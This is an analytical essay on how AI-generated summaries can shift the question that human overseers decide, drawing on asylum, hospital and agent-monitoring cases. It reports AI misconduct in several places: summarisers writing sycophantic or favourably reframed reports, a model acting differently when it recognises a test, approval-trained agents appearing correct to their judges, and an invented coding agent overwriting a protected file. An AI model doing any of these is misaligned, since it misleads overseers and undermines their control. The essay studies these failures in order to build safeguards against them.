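The summary tool is now in general use. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, the Home Office minister Alex Norris cited the pilot's 334 and 95 cases when asked how the department had validated its AI tools. In another answer, Norris said that the tool had become operational a week later and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. That rule is a safeguard, but officials could still read the evidence less closely. In the pilot, those with summaries spent a third less time on transcripts.

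*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, is based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group wants the Home Office to suspend its asylum tool. It reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, that officials don't tell claimants about it, and that the Home Office plans no independent audit.

Specialists no longer read every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, about 0.3% of the total, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. Of these, 22% failed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the number as 45. Specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed.

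If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 16% to 28%, so the rise from 9% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the criteria for failing a summary are unclear and may have become stricter since the pilot. Most of the faulty summaries now presumably reach an official, whereas specialists in the pilot removed the ones they found. Nobody has published a test of how the faulty summaries affect decisions.

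Asylum claimants are best placed to notice when the AI summary has the wrong emphasis, but they never see it and so can't correct it, according to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and described in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

There is also little sign yet that the system as a whole has become faster. EIN reports about 42% fewer asylum decisions per month since April than in the same period of 2025, and a 29% longer average wait between interview and decision. Many things other than the tool could explain this.

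The chief inspector may look into the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools. His office, which is choosing next year's inspection topics, has asked Open Rights Group for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### When different wording helps the reader

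A tester can also score a summary by what its reader can do with it. Researchers tried this in 2026 with 48 invented languages. For each language, Claude models studied 100 phrases with English translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar. Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model, then used the summary and a glossary to translate 40 new phrases.

| What Gemma had besides the glossary | New phrases translated correctly |
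|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's best summary, limited to 150 tokens | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The short summary was about as useful as the full material it summarised. A model's skill at the task was a poor predictor of how well it explained the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly, against 99% for Opus, yet Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples. An organisation's best model for analysing agent logs may therefore not be its best model for summarising them for an overseer.

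Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the complete rulebook that the researchers had used to build the language. To test whether this was because the summary left out rare rules that Gemma would misapply, the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules in the summary. Gemma still did better with the summary, so most of the benefit came from how Opus rephrased the rules.

This makes it harder to justify requiring a summary to keep its source's wording. "Violations got through in 3 of the 40 long tasks" could become "On long tasks, about 1 run in 13 broke a rule and nothing stopped it." An overseer might find the new wording easier to act on, and the specification for the coding agent allows it as long as the totals appear too. But many readers would also find it easier to read the rephrasing "97% of runs kept to the rules." Testing readers on questions with known answers can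 show whether a wording helps them decide correctly or only makes deciding feel easier.

The best summary length depended on the task. Gemma's translations became less accurate once summaries exceeded 150 or 200 tokens. Longer summaries did no harm when Gemma only had to judge whether someone else's translation was correct, which is closer to an overseer's job. Its accuracy on that task reached 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

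When half of the examples had the wrong word order, Sonnet still stated a rule for word order in its summaries, while Opus often declined to. An overseer would much prefer Opus's behaviour when the evidence on long tasks is limited.

However, translation is an easy test case because each phrase has a right answer and the summariser knew exactly what its reader would have to do. There was also no burden of proof to reverse and no dissenting reviewer to leave out. The researchers assumed that the summariser was not trying to mislead anyone.

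### Language models as readers

Gemma was easy to test because it is a model. If models reacted to framing as people do, an organisation could run a reader test every week without taking up its overseers' time.

In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

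The models reacted to the added clauses somewhat as people did. Their correlations with the human judgements were 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Both people and models changed their verdict more often when a negative sentence gained a positive clause than when a positive sentence gained a negative one. But a correlation of 0.61 means that people's reactions account for only about 37% of the variation in the model's, and some of the disagreements were systematic. For example, all five people still considered "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive, while GPT-5-mini called it negative. Such a model might give a dissent at the end of a summary more weight than a busy overseer would, and so approve summaries whose dissent people would overlook.

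The experiment is also quite different from a reader test. The extra clause adds new information, so the sentences don't reframe the same facts. People also judged only the tone of a sentence and made no decisions.

Experiments in which models make choices give widely different results. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), switching between two logically equivalent prompts raised the share of models choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. This 64.5-point gap is about three times the typical gap in human studies modelled on the disease problem, though the tasks differ. In *FRAGILE*, a benchmark of moral, medical and legal cases, models also change their decisions when the facts stay the same. By contrast, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss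 wording.

The same model can show almost no framing effect or a large one, depending on the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model nearly always took the sure option, and the wording made almost no difference. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time when the options were worded as gains and 38% when they were worded as losses. It may have been reproducing a textbook result, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised a test. A tester who mentions framing in the prompt could therefore measure what the model has learned about human choices instead of how a summary's wording affects it.

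A model also can't provide the sample size that an equivalence test needs. The models in Lior and colleagues' study agreed with each other more than people did, and 1,700 runs of one model are more like one reader answering 1,700 times than like 1,700 different readers.

Model readers are still useful for choosing which requests to show to people. A tester could have a model decide each of 200 requests twice, once from the record and once from the summary, and give overseers the requests on which its two decisions differ. The tester should also give them a random sample of the other requests, because a success rate in a summary might sway a person but not the model.

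## Summaries of summaries, and summaries trained on approval

Tests on single summaries can understate how often overseers end up with a changed question. If an organisation summarises its summaries, the frame can change several times before anyone reads the result. If it trains its summariser on overseers' approval, or picks the draft they like best, a rare kind of reframing can become common.

### How OpenAI summarised whole books

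Layered summaries entered scalable oversight through an OpenAI project, which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted people to supervise a model's summaries of novels without reading the novels. Reading a book and summarising it took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as summarising one small part. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so the work went in steps:

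1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarises each passage in up to 128 tokens, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries and the model summarises them, which leaves about 20.
4. The process repeats, with up to 8 summaries joined at a time, until one remains. A typical book needs four layers in all.

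People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing between pairs of summaries the model had written. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser then learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People compared each summary only with the text it was written from, which above the bottom layer was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, but decided against this because of the models' short context and the extra complexity.

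Labellers who had read the books rated the final summaries lower than other labellers had rated the work at any single layer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from layer to layer. For example, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The input to every layer above would then include this error.

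Wu and colleagues also worry about details that are too small for any chapter summary but together form a major theme, such as hints of growing resentment. Similarly, a violation by the coding agent can look minor in the log of one run. If the lowest-level summaries leave out the three violations that got through, the summaries built on them can't show that all three occurred in long tasks.

### Layered review of AI activity

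Many current models can read a whole novel at once, but records of AI activity are often much longer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitored models that operate computers. A model condensed each interaction from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It then summarised hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, in a report that cited representative interactions.

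Summarizing summaries can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button might be part of a software test, but thousands of such requests might come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

Anthropic staff rated 96% of the lower-layer summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The upper reports were harder to rate because they contained more abstract inferences. When a reviewer agreed that a report suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable, but this check started only when a report looked worrying, so a report that made a click farm sound like routine testing would not have triggered it.

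Transect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for analysing long agent runs, uses language models to divide a run into phases and label the activity in each. A reviewer can follow any label back to the transcript. Without such safeguards, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect*, analysis by models risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". They demonstrate the tool on an AI research agent's run of almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents. Reviewers still need to know what the labels mean, because Transect labels each helper by the instructions it received. A "security review" label would show that the main agent asked for a review, not that the helper did one.

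### How small shifts add up

If each of four layers of summary has a 5% chance of changing the question, the chance that all four keep it is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%, so the question changes about 19% of the time. A later layer is unlikely to restore the original question unless its instructions include it.

This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful when one model writes them all. The total stays at 5% if every layer fails on the same 5% of records, but reaches 20% if each layer fails on a different 5%.

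Shifts of degree add up differently, because random ones partly cancel. Suppose each layer moves an overseer's impression of the agent by 3 points on a 100-point scale. If every shift is favourable, four layers move it by 12 points. If each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the average change is zero and the typical change is 3 × √4 = 6 points, so a given summary can still be well off. Some of the variation in the book summaries was random, since just moving the cuts between passages changed the results considerably.

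Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, also found evidence of drift in one direction. They had nine models write short arguments from a given position on 112 debate propositions. A fresh copy of the same model then read each argument and chose the writer's position from five options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". With the standard prompts, no model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. All nine were more likely to turn moderate positions into strong ones than the reverse. For GPT-5.4, the published averages imply that 82% of moderate positions came back as strong, but only about 0.5% of strong ones as moderate.

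Liu and colleagues leave longer chains to future work. In one pass, GPT-5.4 preserved "agree" 14.7% of the time and "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time. If a second pass worked like the first, only about 2% of positions that began as "agree" would still be "agree", and almost none of those that had become stronger would return to it.

Some of this drift comes from how the model reads. Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about one proposition. Their majority verdict never turned "disagree" into "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently did so. A person reading the top summary might be less misled than these figures imply, but models do all the reading before that stage. Asking GPT-5.4 to recheck its work as an impartial reviewer, with more reasoning, raised its overall rate from 59% to 78%. Summarising test runs is a different task from arguing a position, so neither rate applies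 directly to the coding agent.

### Passing a text through models many times

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts out of English and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. After 100, it had become $50,000 in compensation paid to a small car.

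Models that only had to rephrase English articles, with instructions to keep the full meaning, also lost facts steadily over 100 rounds. In the translation tests, stricter prompts and a lower temperature, which reduces randomness, both helped. With almost no randomness, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Mohamed and colleagues used small models and measured facts and wording, not frames. Their results therefore show that errors can accumulate, but not how often a question would change.

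*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used chains of 50 rewrites from 20 starting texts to test whether texts drift towards particular values, called attractors. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when models had to rephrase the text, but more when they had freer instructions, such as to continue it.

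To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fit a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach I / (1 − s). With invented values of I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after two, while a glowing one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then 0.56. The two texts end up sounding alike, which would make it harder for an overseer to tell a worrying record from a reassuring one. A reviewer's warning that write access would be "reckless" might fade as rude language did, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not include warnings.

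A test of one rewrite may not predict the result of many. When models repeatedly wrote a new text inspired by the previous one, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but considerably more toxic after nine.

Drift does not always grow. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found that when all three agents in a chain had the case evidence, a lean introduced at the first agent shrank by 54% by the third. By contrast, the upper layers of a summary chain usually have only the summaries below them.

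### Comparing the top summary with the bottom record

Checking each layer against the one below can miss a change that builds up gradually. Here is an invented chain for the coding agent:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| One long task | The agent overwrote a settings file that it had orders to leave alone. Nothing stopped it. |
| All 40 long tasks | Violations got through in 3 of the 40 tasks. |
| All 400 runs | The agent broke a rule in 12 runs. An automatic check stopped most of the violations, and the rest occurred in long tasks. |
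| Report to overseers | The agent kept to the rules in 97% of runs, and an automatic check stopped most violations. |

Each text is a defensible summary of the material below it, but an overseer who reads only the report can't tell that long tasks are the problem. A tester should therefore fill in the specification's eight entries once from the top summary and once from the raw record, ignoring the layers in between.

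If the record is too long to read, the tester can sample it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests choosing transcripts at random or strategically. A random sample of 40 of the 400 runs would have about a 73% chance of missing all three violations that got through, while reading the 40 long tasks would find them all. The tester should also check reassuring reports, which a process like Anthropic's might not check.

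The tester can check whether layering itself causes entries to disappear by summarising the same record in one, two and four layers, with the same final length, and seeing when an entry is lost. Wu and colleagues made a rougher comparison using questions about stories. A question-answering model scored 21.0 for overlap with the reference answers when given the joined summaries from just below the top, and 18.5 when given the final summary. The joined summaries were also longer, so the extra layer may not be the only reason for the difference.

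### When approval picks the summary

Suppose a model writes eight drafts and the organisation uses the one its overseers like best. If 10% of drafts are favourable reframings like the 97% summary, and these always win, the chance of getting one is:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Every draft may be entirely true, so a faithfulness check would not help. With 32 drafts, the chance that a favourable one is chosen rises to 97%. But these figures depend heavily on assuming that a favourable draft always beats the others. If a favourable draft is only twice as likely to be chosen as each of its rivals, the chance with eight drafts is about 17%.

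Training on approval can go further, because it changes how often the model writes such drafts. If each round of training doubled the odds of a favourable reframing, the share would rise from 10% to 47% after three rounds and 78% after five. These rates are invented, and the evidence for the steps behind them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models write favourable reframings | Experiment: Giannouris and colleagues' models did so when given an institutional goal |
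| People prefer them | Indirect: Röttger and colleagues' writers tended to prefer the AI's version of their own opinion, and accepted less distorting versions less often |
| Training spreads wording that earns a high reward | Experiment, but not on frames: Wu and colleagues' summariser came to favour openings of the form "X reflects" |
| Training on approval spreads reframings and so changes overseers' decisions | Inference from the other steps |

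Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, explain how raters' mistakes can enter training. A hurried rater overlooks an error, the reward model learns from that rating, and the summariser learns from the reward model. Raters may also favour longer summaries because they seem more complete. Similarly, a rater might rate the 97% summary highly for clarity without noticing that it answers a different question.

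Training on approval can favour bad news as well as good, since a safety team worried about incidents may prefer alarming summaries. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports that summaries from models trained on human feedback instead shift towards a neutral tone. It hypothesises that the shift comes from a penalty developers commonly add to such training, which discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. An organisation therefore has to measure which way its own summariser leans.

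### Whether errors gather where reviewers miss them

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce badly misleading safety research without intending to. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. They argue, but do not test, that training on human approval teaches agents to appear correct to their judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those the judges are least likely to catch.

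Part of the argument applies to frames even without training. Suppose 50 drafts contain a false statement and another 50 change the question. If reviewers catch 90% of the false statements and 20% of the changed questions, 5 drafts with false statements and 40 with changed questions remain. Reframings have gone from half of the flawed drafts to 89%. Training could also create new reframings, which review alone does not. A summariser penalised for false statements and rewarded for approval could still please an overseer who wants good news by changing the frame.

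The rest of the argument is strong when the people giving approval see only the summary, because they have little chance of noticing that the question has changed. It is weaker when they also have the record and the specification, because the specification supplies the criteria that these tasks otherwise lack. Giannouris and colleagues' annotators had the full list of facts and often noticed when a summary was too favourable, so people can spot some reframing when they have something to compare the summary with.

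Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating research outputs that share an assumption as independent evidence. The same mistake can occur in layered summaries. If 40 lower summaries from one model all contain the phrase "no sufficient reason to refuse access", the summary above them may present this as a consensus, although the agreement could come from one habit of phrasing.

### Rewarding answers to the specified question

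An organisation can reward a summariser for how well readers can answer questions from its summary, instead of how much they like it. A separate reader sees only the summary and answers the overseers' question, says what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive, and gives the violation rate on long tasks. The tester marks these answers against the record and the specification. The experiment with invented languages scored summaries in a similar way. Under this rule, a draft that includes the 7.5% should score higher than the 97% summary, even if the 97% summary is more pleasant to read.

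Bowkis and colleagues propose something close to this for large bodies of research. One agent condenses the research into a few new outputs, which are scored on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. But the coding agent's developers might conclude that it performs well, and a summary could convey this perfectly without addressing whether write access is safe. The questions should therefore come from the specification and the answers from the test runs.

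In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues suggest using stance preservation as a training reward. Their results show why a model shouldn't be the only reader. In the test with nine people, individual readers matched the majority's reading 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. A summariser trained with such a reader could learn to write summaries that fit its misreadings. People should therefore answer the questions for a share of the summaries.

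Half of the training records should justify refusal, so that a summariser can't score well by always implying approval. The tester should also hold back some questions, such as where violations cluster, so that the summariser can't succeed by printing a memorised list of answers.

Ratings can still help judge whether a summary is readable. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend mixing in summaries that experts have already rated, and excluding anyone whose ratings differ too much from the experts'. The two summaries of the coding agent would work well for this, and ratings from anyone who prefers the 97% summary should not be used to train the reward model.

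## Safeguards in writing, presenting and sampling summaries

An organisation that buys its summariser usually can't retrain it but can change its instructions, lay out the summaries differently and check some of them against the records they summarise.

### Changing how the model writes

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of reducing the distortions they had measured. Three are for fact-checking news, and the best of these has the model state its confidence with each answer. The other 15 are for summaries. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews, using the same two measures as before.

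| Method | What it does | Sentiment changed | Opening overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request for a summary | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Self-awareness prompt | Tells the model to avoid framing bias, keep the sentiment and cover the middle | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Chain of thought | Has the model describe the beginning, middle and end first | 15.3% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the blanks | Gives the model a form with a blank for each part | 15.2% | 21.9% |
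| Imagined biases | Has the model imagine how bias would distort its draft, then rewrite it | 14.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-critique | Has the model criticise its draft's coverage, then rewrite it | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Merged summaries | Summarises each third separately and merges the results | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Equal space | Gives each third of the source a third of the summary | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Reordering | Sorts passages by how much attention the model paid them | 16.9% | 17.5% |
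| Shuffling | Puts the source's sentences in random order | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Forced coverage | Makes words from neglected parts more likely | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| Word weighting | Makes negative words less likely and key words from the middle more likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mirostat | Adjusts randomness to keep the text about equally predictable throughout | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Rejection sampling | Blocks words that would make coverage more uneven | 14.3% | 18.9% |
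| Self-debiasing | Makes words less likely if a deliberately biased prompt favours them | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| Explained choices | Has the model explain its words, and rejects any that skip the middle or flip the sentiment | 16.1% | 18.9% |

Only three of the 15 methods reduced changes of sentiment. The best, word weighting, reduced them by 0.9 percentage points, or 9 reviews in 1,000, which could easily be chance. All 15 increased the overweighting of openings, including those designed to correct it.

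Across three models and both kinds of text, the methods reduced changes of sentiment in 27 of 90 comparisons. Fifteen of those 27 were for Phi-3-mini on reviews, where sentiment changes were unusually common to begin with. The methods reduced overweighting in only one of the 90 comparisons.

The methods may have done less harm than these figures suggest. The five methods that only change the prompt had similar scores, all very different from the plain request's, which suggests the plain summaries also differed in some other way, such as length. All three models are also small and old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

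Instructions to preserve framing are easy to add but unreliable. In the rewriting studies, with the self-awareness prompt, Llama-3-8B's rate of sentiment changes in interviews fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, but a smaller Llama model's rate on reviews rose from 14.9% to 24.0%.

Controlling word choice is riskier in a safety summary than in a product review. The word-weighting method multiplies the probability of each negative word by 0.3. If a model was equally likely to write "violations" or "events", the chance of "violations" would fall from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or about 23%. The sentiment score might improve while the summary omitted "violations", the word the overseer most needed to see.

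Giving each part of the source equal space has a different weakness. If the coding agent's developers spend two thirds of their report on successes, the summary will too. Allocating space by the entries in the specification makes more sense, so that long tasks and dissent each get a sentence even if the record covers them only briefly.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a similar approach for patients with heart failure. The model uses the patient's record to answer a fixed list of questions about the disease, and the answers become the summary. In a pilot, physicians who frequently relied on these summaries reviewed records faster with no loss of accuracy. Those physicians may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result is more encouraging than any in the table.

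### Laying out the summary

A program can copy the question, the burden of proof and the options from the specification to the top of every summary, so that the model cannot reword them. Reading them takes the overseer only a few seconds. The question-recovery test is still needed, because the evidence below them may answer a different question.

The specification already calls for counts with their complements, both overall and for each group of runs. A program can check that each count and its complement add up to the total, for example that 388 and 12 make 400.

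Quotations are easy to check too, because a program can search the record for the exact words. A quotation can still mislead by stopping too early, for example just before "but I only looked at five". Quoting whole sentences prevents the worst cases but makes the summary longer.

Dissent should appear in the dissenter's own words, and ideally the dissenter should choose the passage. But a vivid phrase like "It would be reckless" can influence readers more than a page of numbers. Quoting someone from the majority as well reduces that risk.

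### Linked summaries in hospitals

An overseer can check a claim much faster if it links to its source. Officials in the asylum pilot had no such links and had to search the transcripts.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) shows why hospitals want links. At NYU Langone Health in New York, ten junior doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. For each patient, they spent 10 minutes reading the record and then had 3 minutes to improve each of two drafts, one by the patient's physicians and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

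They rated the AI versions as more complete. But they found fewer false or invented details in the physicians' version in 26% of comparisons, and fewer in the AI version in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short for the editors to notice subtle errors. An overseer with thirty requests a day often has less than ten minutes for each.

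NYU Langone now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker’s Hospital Review), the hospital wants to counter people's tendency to trust polished AI text and overlook its mistakes. It added the links after the study, so the study doesn't show whether they help.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested more precise links. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens at the sentence that matches it best. The 46 clinicians who tried this on invented patients rated its usability at 86 out of 100 on average, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

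The software marks a summary sentence as verified if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.70 to that of a source sentence. This is a concern because similar sentences can contradict each other, as "The agent is safe on long tasks" and "The agent is not safe on long tasks" do. The software also gives each summary sentence only one link, but a claim about "3 of the 40 long tasks" depends on 40 logs.

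Links can reassure people even when they lead to poor evidence. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with AI answers did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations. An organisation should therefore plant some bad links and count how many its overseers find.

### Why links don't check emphasis

The 97% summary would pass a check of every link, just as it passes a faithfulness check. It omits the number of long tasks, so it has no link for that number, and no link can show that the success rate should not have come first.

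To help catch omissions, a program could list the passages in the record that no sentence of the summary links to. For 400 test runs the list would be far too long to read, so the specification should limit it to passages that matter, such as every violation that got through and every dissent. The overseer would then see at once if the summary omitted one. The list still wouldn't help if the summary mentioned all of these passages but put the dissent in its last line.

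### A second summary for the opposite answer

Overseers can expose emphasis by having the model summarise the record twice, once for someone inclined to grant access and once for someone inclined to refuse it. Medical summaries suggest that the two could differ considerably. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a viewpoint article that Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024. Goodman had ChatGPT-4 summarise a hypothetical patient's earlier hospital admissions, and the summaries differed in clinically important ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a suspected heart attack or suspected pneumonia.

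*Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) reports that the viewpoint calls this sycophancy and compares it to an eager assistant who tailors answers to the boss's expectations. Opposed summaries use the same tendency deliberately. If one omits the 40 long tasks and the other opens with them, the overseer knows where to look in the record. Experiments with competing frames also give some reason to expect that seeing both summaries would weaken the effect of either.

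The disadvantage is that a model asked to argue for refusal will nearly always find an argument. Suppose the agent had completed 4,000 runs, 1,000 of them long, without breaking a rule, and all four reviewers wanted to grant access. The summary arguing for refusal could still truthfully say that the tests didn't use live systems, that no task lasted more than a day and that all the reviewers work for the company. Placed next to an equally long summary in favour, it would make the decision look like an open question.

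Both summaries should therefore include the same table of counts, and the instructions should allow the model to answer "The record contains no substantial case for refusal." Two summaries also take twice as long to read, so for routine requests a checker can compare them and pass on only the facts that appear in just one.

### A checker that sees the specification

Hospitals have begun to use models to check summaries. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, models closely reproduced clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries. They did worse on changes to medication, perhaps because the wording varied and clinicians disagreed more. Models could find it difficult to check how summaries treat dissent and burden of proof for similar reasons. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel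 of models flags facts in summaries of cancer research for readers to verify in the original.

A checker for an overseer's summary needs the specification as well as the record. With only the record, it can confirm that 97% of runs kept to the rules, but it can't detect that the summary omits an option and reverses the burden of proof. Checking against both takes very few resources per summary, but a checker that tends to make the same errors as the summariser may miss these changes, so people still have to check some summaries themselves.

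### Reading some full records

Random checks show how often the other safeguards fail. Suppose 5% of summaries reframe their records and the overseer compares 60 random summaries with the full records. The chance of finding no reframed summary is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If 60 checks find no problems, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* checks without a problem rule out rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 checks.

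This assumes that the person checking always notices reframing. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of finding nothing in 60 checks rises to 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22%, and they would need about 119 checks for the same confidence. The organisation can estimate how much they miss by mixing in a few deliberately reframed summaries.

Checks that do find reframing give only a rough estimate of its rate. If 3 of 60 sampled summaries are reframed, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Sampling also misses most reframed summaries. If an office handles 600 requests a month and 5% of the summaries are reframed, checking 60 will find about 3 of them, and overseers will rely on the other 27.

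The main drawback is the reading time. Reading 60 transcripts of 10,000 words each takes a working week, and if the records were longer, the overseer would have to read only samples from each.

Overseers should check a random sample of summaries, because the harmful ones may look ordinary. For each one, they should read the record and reach a decision before opening the summary. Otherwise they may look for evidence that the summary is right, as participants in Recchia and colleagues' study seem to have done with GPT-4's answers.

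### Standards for clinical summaries

Standards for what summaries should emphasise can develop slowly. In medicine, Goodman, Yi and Morgan objected in 2024 that AI-written clinical summaries had no comprehensive standards beyond a general expectation of accuracy and brevity. When Goodman ran the same prompt on the same discharge documents more than once, the summaries emphasised different parts of the patient's history. In another test, the model added "fever" to a report that mentioned only chills and a dry cough, an addition that could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia.

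According to EHRIntelligence, the viewpoint recommends:

- standards that go beyond accuracy and include tests for sycophancy and for small errors with clinical consequences
- clinical studies of benefits and harms before hospitals use the tools widely
- clearer rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on when a request for a summary turns the software into a medical device.

There has been some progress on standards. NYU Langone's doctors found no agreed definition of a good hospital summary, so they wrote one that requires a summary to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented details. Subramanian and Rosner also point to PDSQI-9, a validated scoring scheme that covers citations and stigmatising language. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes tests in which models used PDSQI-9 to score 200 patient summaries. But scoring one summary at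 a time can't detect sycophancy, because that requires changing the doctor's suspicion and comparing the resulting summaries.

Researchers have also compared AI summaries with physicians' own. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) had 22 physicians evaluate summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing who wrote them. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated AI's one-line summaries higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but felt the physicians' versions offered more contextual nuance. These ratings don't show whether doctors would treat a patient differently depending on which version they read. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial, but the only outcomes Becker's Hospital Review mentions are the quality of notes and the time spent on them.

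Software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria in the FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. One criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions fails this test because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The guidance isn't binding, and Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that it doesn't address the wider range of documentation tools now entering clinics. Like links, independent review is of limited help when a summary leaves something out.

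### The coding-agent summary, repaired

Here is the 97% summary rewritten with these safeguards. The reviewers' words and the details of what they read are invented, like the rest of the record. On screen, each statement about the tests or the reviewers would link to its source.

> Has it been shown that this coding agent can safely be given write access to production systems? Whoever wants access has to show that it is safe, and if the tests leave this open, the answer is no. The options are to grant access, refuse it, or grant it for short tasks only. The agent kept to the rules in 388 of 400 test runs and broke a rule in the other 12. An automatic check stopped 9 of these violations, and 3 got through. On long tasks, violations got through in 3 of 40 runs and not in the other 37, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 2% to about 20%. On short tasks, violations got through in none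 of 360 runs, and the true rate could be as high as about 1%. No run took place on live systems. Three of the four reviewers would grant access. One of them wrote: "I think long tasks are probably safe, but I only looked at five." The fourth, who read the logs of all 40 long tasks, would refuse: "It would be reckless to give this agent write access. It overwrote a settings file that it had orders to leave alone, and nothing stopped it."

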